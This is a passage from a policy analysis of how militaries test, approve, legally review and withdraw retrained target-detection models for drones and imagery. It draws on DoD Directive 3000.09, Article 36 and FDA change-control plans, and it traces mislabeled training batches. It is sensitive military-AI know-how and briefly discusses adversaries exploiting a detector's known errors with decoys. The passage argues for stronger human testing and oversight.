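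A low limit is acceptable if a warning leads only to a closer look. If each warning automatically starts a retraining run, ten needless warnings a year mean ten unnecessary updates, each of which could introduce new errors. Leest and colleagues describe "alert fatigue" among engineers who receive many warnings about models they didn't build. They propose that experts list likely events in advance, along with how each would change the data and what to do about it. When the data change, software searches the list for the event that best fits the change.

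Drift may not require retraining. Fog will lift by itself, and when winter returns, last year's model may be enough. If an armoured unit has just withdrawn, nine in ten of the detector's boxes may suddenly be wrong even though the detector works as before. An intelligence officer who knows about the withdrawal can explain the errors to the engineers before they spend a week retraining it.

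## Testing, approving and withdrawing updated models

If a detector needs retraining, somebody has to decide whether the new version is fit to use. The Pentagon built its weapons tests around aircraft, ships and missiles, whose designs change every few years, so a test can take months and its results still apply to the weapon that troops receive. A detector retrained every six days would be on its fifteenth version by the end of a three-month test. But skipping the test is risky, because an update can introduce errors in cases that the old version got right, and units would discover those errors by acting on them.

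### A release check in six steps

1. Engineers fix the candidate's weights and threshold, and convert the model for the computer it will run on.
2. They run the candidate and the current version on the same reference test set and compare the results by class, terrain and season.
3. They count the targets that only the current version finds, and reject the candidate if there are more than a limit set in advance.
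4. In a shadow trial, the candidate runs on live footage. Software records its boxes but shows operators only the current version's.
5. A few units use the candidate.
6. The other units receive it, and all of them keep the old version ready to reinstall.

Shrinking a model to fit a drone can change its output. In Project AMMO's loop, developers validate a model before software shrinks it, so it would make sense to test it again afterwards.

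The comparison in step 2 quickly runs short of images. Eight classes, four terrains and three seasons make 96 combinations, and a test set with thousands of tanks may include only two rocket launchers in snow. If testers flag every drop that chance would produce 5% of the time, they will flag about five combinations even when the two versions are equally good. A flag is therefore a reason to label more images of that combination before rejecting the candidate.

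Suppose the test set shows 300 tanks. The current version finds 240 of them, and the candidate finds 18 new ones but loses 12. Recall rises by two points, but if the two versions were equally good, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. The 12 lost tanks are 5% of those the current version found, so a 3% limit on such losses would block the release. Someone should also look at the images of the lost tanks, because if ten were in snow, the candidate could still be useful to a unit in the desert.

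The shadow trial saves labor because annotators can concentrate on the boxes where the versions disagree. In an illustrative week, both versions draw the same 9,000 boxes, the current version draws 400 others and the candidate draws 600 others. Annotators check those 1,000 without knowing which version drew them:

| | Correct | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Only the current version | 250 | 150 |
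| Only the candidate | 330 | 270 |

The candidate would find 80 more targets and raise 120 more false alarms, and a commander can decide whether that is a good trade. The trial can't show whether both versions missed a tank, or how operators would react to the candidate's boxes. If the current version's detections determine where the drones fly next, the footage is also limited to those places.

The limited release shows how operators react but is unlikely to reveal rare errors. If a dangerous error occurs on average once in 1,000 flight hours and the first units fly 400 hours, they have only about a one-in-three chance of encountering it.

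Rolling back to the old version is fast only if each unit already has that version stored with the threshold and class list it used. Doing so also restores the old version's errors. If engineers updated the model because it mistook a new decoy for a real target, the old version will make that mistake again.

### How long a check can take

A check also delays good updates. In the earlier illustration, enemy crews adopted a new disguise every 60 days and recall fell from 80% to 40% until an update arrived, six days later at best. Suppose that some updates are bad and cut recall to 20% for the rest of the period, and that a release check stops all of them. Average recall over the 60 days would be:

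| | Good update | Bad update |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 76% | 22% |
| Three-day check | 74% | 40% |
| Ten-day check | 69% | 40% |

On these numbers, the ten-day check is worthwhile only if more than about a quarter of updates are bad, while the three-day check is worthwhile if more than a tenth are. Shortening the check by automating the comparison and running the shadow trial on stored footage could therefore matter as much as adding more tests.

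However, the table shows only recall, not false alarms. A false alarm on a bus wastes a few seconds of an analyst's time, but it could kill the passengers if the detector chooses targets for a weapon. A longer check is therefore easier to justify for the weapon.

### Which detectors Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find possible targets and point them out.

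| Use of the detector | Directive's testing rules | Approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses targets for a weapon that attacks them on its own | Apply | Required, with exceptions such as some defences of bases and ships |
| Marks targets on an armed drone for an operator to select | Apply | Not required |
| Runs on an unarmed drone | Do not apply to the drone | Not required |
| Marks satellite images at a headquarters | Probably do not apply | Not required |

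AMMO's mine-hunting drones appear to belong in the third row. The fourth row, which includes much of Maven's work, is open to dispute. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still read the directive as a policy about drones and munitions, while software increasingly determines what those weapons strike. It proposes that the definition of autonomous weapons include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Even under that wording, a detector that only proposes targets to an analyst might not qualify.

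### What has to happen after a change

Autonomous weapons that need senior approval must get it from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version must be approved again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval doesn't cover it.

The directive gives no figure for "substantially", so whether an approval covers an updated model depends largely on how broadly officials worded it. If they approved attacks on tanks in open country in any season, a version retrained on more snow images would probably be covered, while one retrained for jungle would not. It is hard to know how officials apply this in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson would not comment on the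 review of any particular weapon.

The testing rules are broader and also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. Changes made after a weapon's initial operational test must undergo "appropriate" testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers should use automated tools, such as simulations, whenever feasible. Any new or revised operating state calls for additional tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may call for a new operational test of the whole system.

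These triggers suit conventional software better than a retrained detector. A drone's operating states might be searching, tracking and attacking. Retraining doesn't change these states but can change which vehicles the drone tracks, so an update could introduce serious errors without triggering the heavier tests. A separate rule partly addresses this by requiring monitoring for changes in the design or environment that call for more testing.

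The directive also requires tests before fielding to show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is sensible, but a detector retrained in a week could still be unsafe. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the testing rules, which are in a different section.

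### An overdue rewrite and a smaller test office

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the latest public version.

The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security, including methods for sustaining high-security systems once they are in use. These methods could matter more for detectors than a new definition of autonomy, because they may apply to software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Congress's defense act for fiscal year 2026 also requires a standardized framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon already uses, according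 to LawAI.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried that the rewrite would weaken the checks. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". He warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He added that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such incidents, hoping that host countries would then restrict US bases. An enemy who learned that a new version mistook a certain kind of bus for a missile launcher might park launchers near those buses to provoke a mistaken strike.

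The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, is partly responsible for enforcing the testing rules. Under the directive, it sets standards for testing changes made after the initial operational test and can order additional tests. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office roughly in half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The armed services run most tests themselves, so a retrained detector can still be tested thoroughly. But there are now fewer people outside the services to check that testing, while updates are becoming more frequent.

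### NGA accredits the process

NGA has taken a different approach, which may suit frequent updates better. In September 2024, it launched a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM (NGA, 2024). The pilot evaluates the "methodology and robustness" of a programme's procedures for developing and testing models, rather than the models themselves. Vice Adm. Whitworth hoped it would become a "pathfinder" for the Pentagon and other intelligence agencies, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push*.

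NGA didn't say in its announcement whether a programme must seek accreditation again after retraining a model. If the accreditation applies to the procedures, it could reasonably remain valid after an update that followed them. A change of labeling contractor or a new reference test set would then be a better reason to repeat accreditation than adding another thousand labels.

Even a good, accredited process can produce a bad model. A team may split its data correctly, review its labels twice and still release a version that misses tanks in fog because nobody had filmed tanks in those conditions. Each version therefore needs its own release check, and accreditation could usefully cover whether a programme carries out this check.

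### Is a retrained detector a new weapon?

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty doesn't mention software updates, so lawyers have to decide when a retrained model counts as new.

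The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews covers weapons that are modified after passing a review. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy, Directive 3000.09, requires legal reviews of the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of the weapons it covers. Neither text makes clear whether adding a few thousand new labels counts as a modification.

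On a narrower view, a new legal review is needed only when a change affects what the weapon does or where it can lawfully be used. The closest official example is the Pentagon's rule that senior officials review a system again only for changes outside the scope of their earlier approval, although that is a policy review.

There is also disagreement about whether Article 36 reviews should cover detectors that are not part of a weapon. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that the reviews should extend to AI systems that support military decisions. If states accepted that, the question of whether retraining requires a new review would apply to Maven as well as to armed drones.

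Taken literally, the broad view would require about 60 legal reviews a year for a detector updated every six days. Most would have the same result as the one before, and lawyers would probably start approving them as quickly as Maven's officer clicked "accept". But under the narrow view, an unlawful version could go unreviewed. The law prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. A new version that attacked buses as readily as armoured vehicles could violate that rule even if the missile, missions and list of classes had not changed.

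A measured change in behaviour is probably the better trigger for a new legal review. Lawyers could approve a weapon based on stated error rates, including those for civilians and civilian vehicles. They would review it again if an update exceeded those rates, added a class or extended the weapon to a new kind of terrain. This works only if lawyers see the test results broken down by condition, because an average could hide the increase that matters to them.

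### Approval in advance, as for medical software

Makers of medical AI have a similar problem. New images may improve a scanner's software, but US regulators have to authorize significant changes. In 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, and the Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. Any other significant change goes through the usual process.

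A military plan might allow engineers to retrain a detector on new images of 12 listed vehicles, as long as recall fell by no more than two points in any listed terrain and false alarms on civilian vehicles did not rise. Adding a class or a new type of camera would need new approval. Officials could already write such limits into a senior approval under Directive 3000.09, because the directive ties the need for a new review to the scope of the previous one.

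The plan would be weaker than its medical counterpart. The Pentagon would be approving its own weapons, whereas the FDA doesn't use the devices it authorizes. Hospitals can often confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy or by following the patient, but an army may never learn what was under the trees. Enemies can also respond to a new detector, for example with inflatable decoys, so a list of foreseeable changes would go out of date faster in war than in medicine. The FDA publishes information about authorized devices and reports of harm, which lets outsiders notice patterns, but most of the equivalent military records would be secret.

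### Tracing a bad batch of labels

A release check can't catch every bad update, and engineers sometimes discover only later that labels were wrong. Suppose a contractor's instructions led annotators to label 1,200 inflatable decoys as tanks in March. If each label's record includes the date, annotator, sensor and model version, engineers can search for the whole batch in minutes. Without those fields, they may have to look through the archive image by image.

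Developers should quarantine a mislabeled batch instead of erasing it, because the images are useful once an annotator has corrected the labels. They also need to find copies of the images. Training software may have made altered versions, and some images may have reached the reference test set, where their wrong labels would raise the score of a detector that marks decoys as tanks.

Removing the batch from the archive does nothing to a detector that has already trained on it. The detector doesn't look anything up in the archive when it examines a new image. It uses its weights, which the 1,200 labels helped to set. Engineers can't simply subtract their effect, because each adjustment during training depended on all the adjustments before it. The influence can also pass to later versions:

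| Version | How engineers made it | Affected by the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Trained before March | No |
| 4.3 | Trained on the archive with the batch | Yes |
| 4.4 | Fine-tuned from 4.3 on correct snow images | Yes |
| 4.5 | Trained from scratch after engineers deleted the batch | Possibly |

Version 4.4 may still mistake decoys for tanks, although every label in its own training batch was right. Version 4.5 may also be unsafe if reviewers accepted more decoys that 4.3 had marked as tanks, say 900 over six weeks in the field. Deleting the March batch would not remove those labels, because they are not part of it. To find them, engineers need to search for boxes that reviewers accepted while 4.3 or 4.4 was running, and have annotators check the ones marked "tank".

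The most reliable repair is to train again from scratch on the corrected archive, which took 14 hours in the earlier illustration. Engineers can also restart from 4.2, the last clean version, and train it on the later images with corrected labels. Fine-tuning 4.3 on the corrected decoys is faster still, but it may fix only the types of decoy in the batch, so the model would need testing on others.

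NGA says on its website that it aims to build a common platform to manage labels, models and detections together, which should make tracing easier if it is completed. The White House memorandum calls for defence and intelligence agencies to exchange data and models, which will make tracing harder because a bad batch could end up in archives that its owner doesn't control. Each shared dataset would need a version number and a list of recipients.

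### Who can order a withdrawal

Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate a weapon's functions, which lets them stop using a faulty weapon. It also requires commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with their testing and approval. The directive names the officials who approve a weapon, but it doesn't say who must recall a bad update from every unit.

The contractor that trained the model may be the first to discover a problem, but it probably can't withdraw the model alone. The White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects units from losing a detector during a battle because of a commercial dispute. It also means that a contractor who finds bad labels outside working hours needs to be able to reach a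 government official who can approve the withdrawal.

Programmes could name that official in advance and make it easier to withdraw a version than to release one. An operator could switch off a faulty detector immediately, and an engineer on duty could return every unit to the previous version. Reinstating the withdrawn version would require the full release check. The official would still have to weigh the alternatives, since a unit under attack may be safer with a flawed detector than with none.

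Reinstalling the old model doesn't recall the detections that the bad one already produced. NGA feeds Maven's detections into several other platforms, where a decoy marked as a tank could remain on a map or a list of possible targets. Whoever orders the withdrawal therefore has to find out who received those detections and warn them before someone acts on one.
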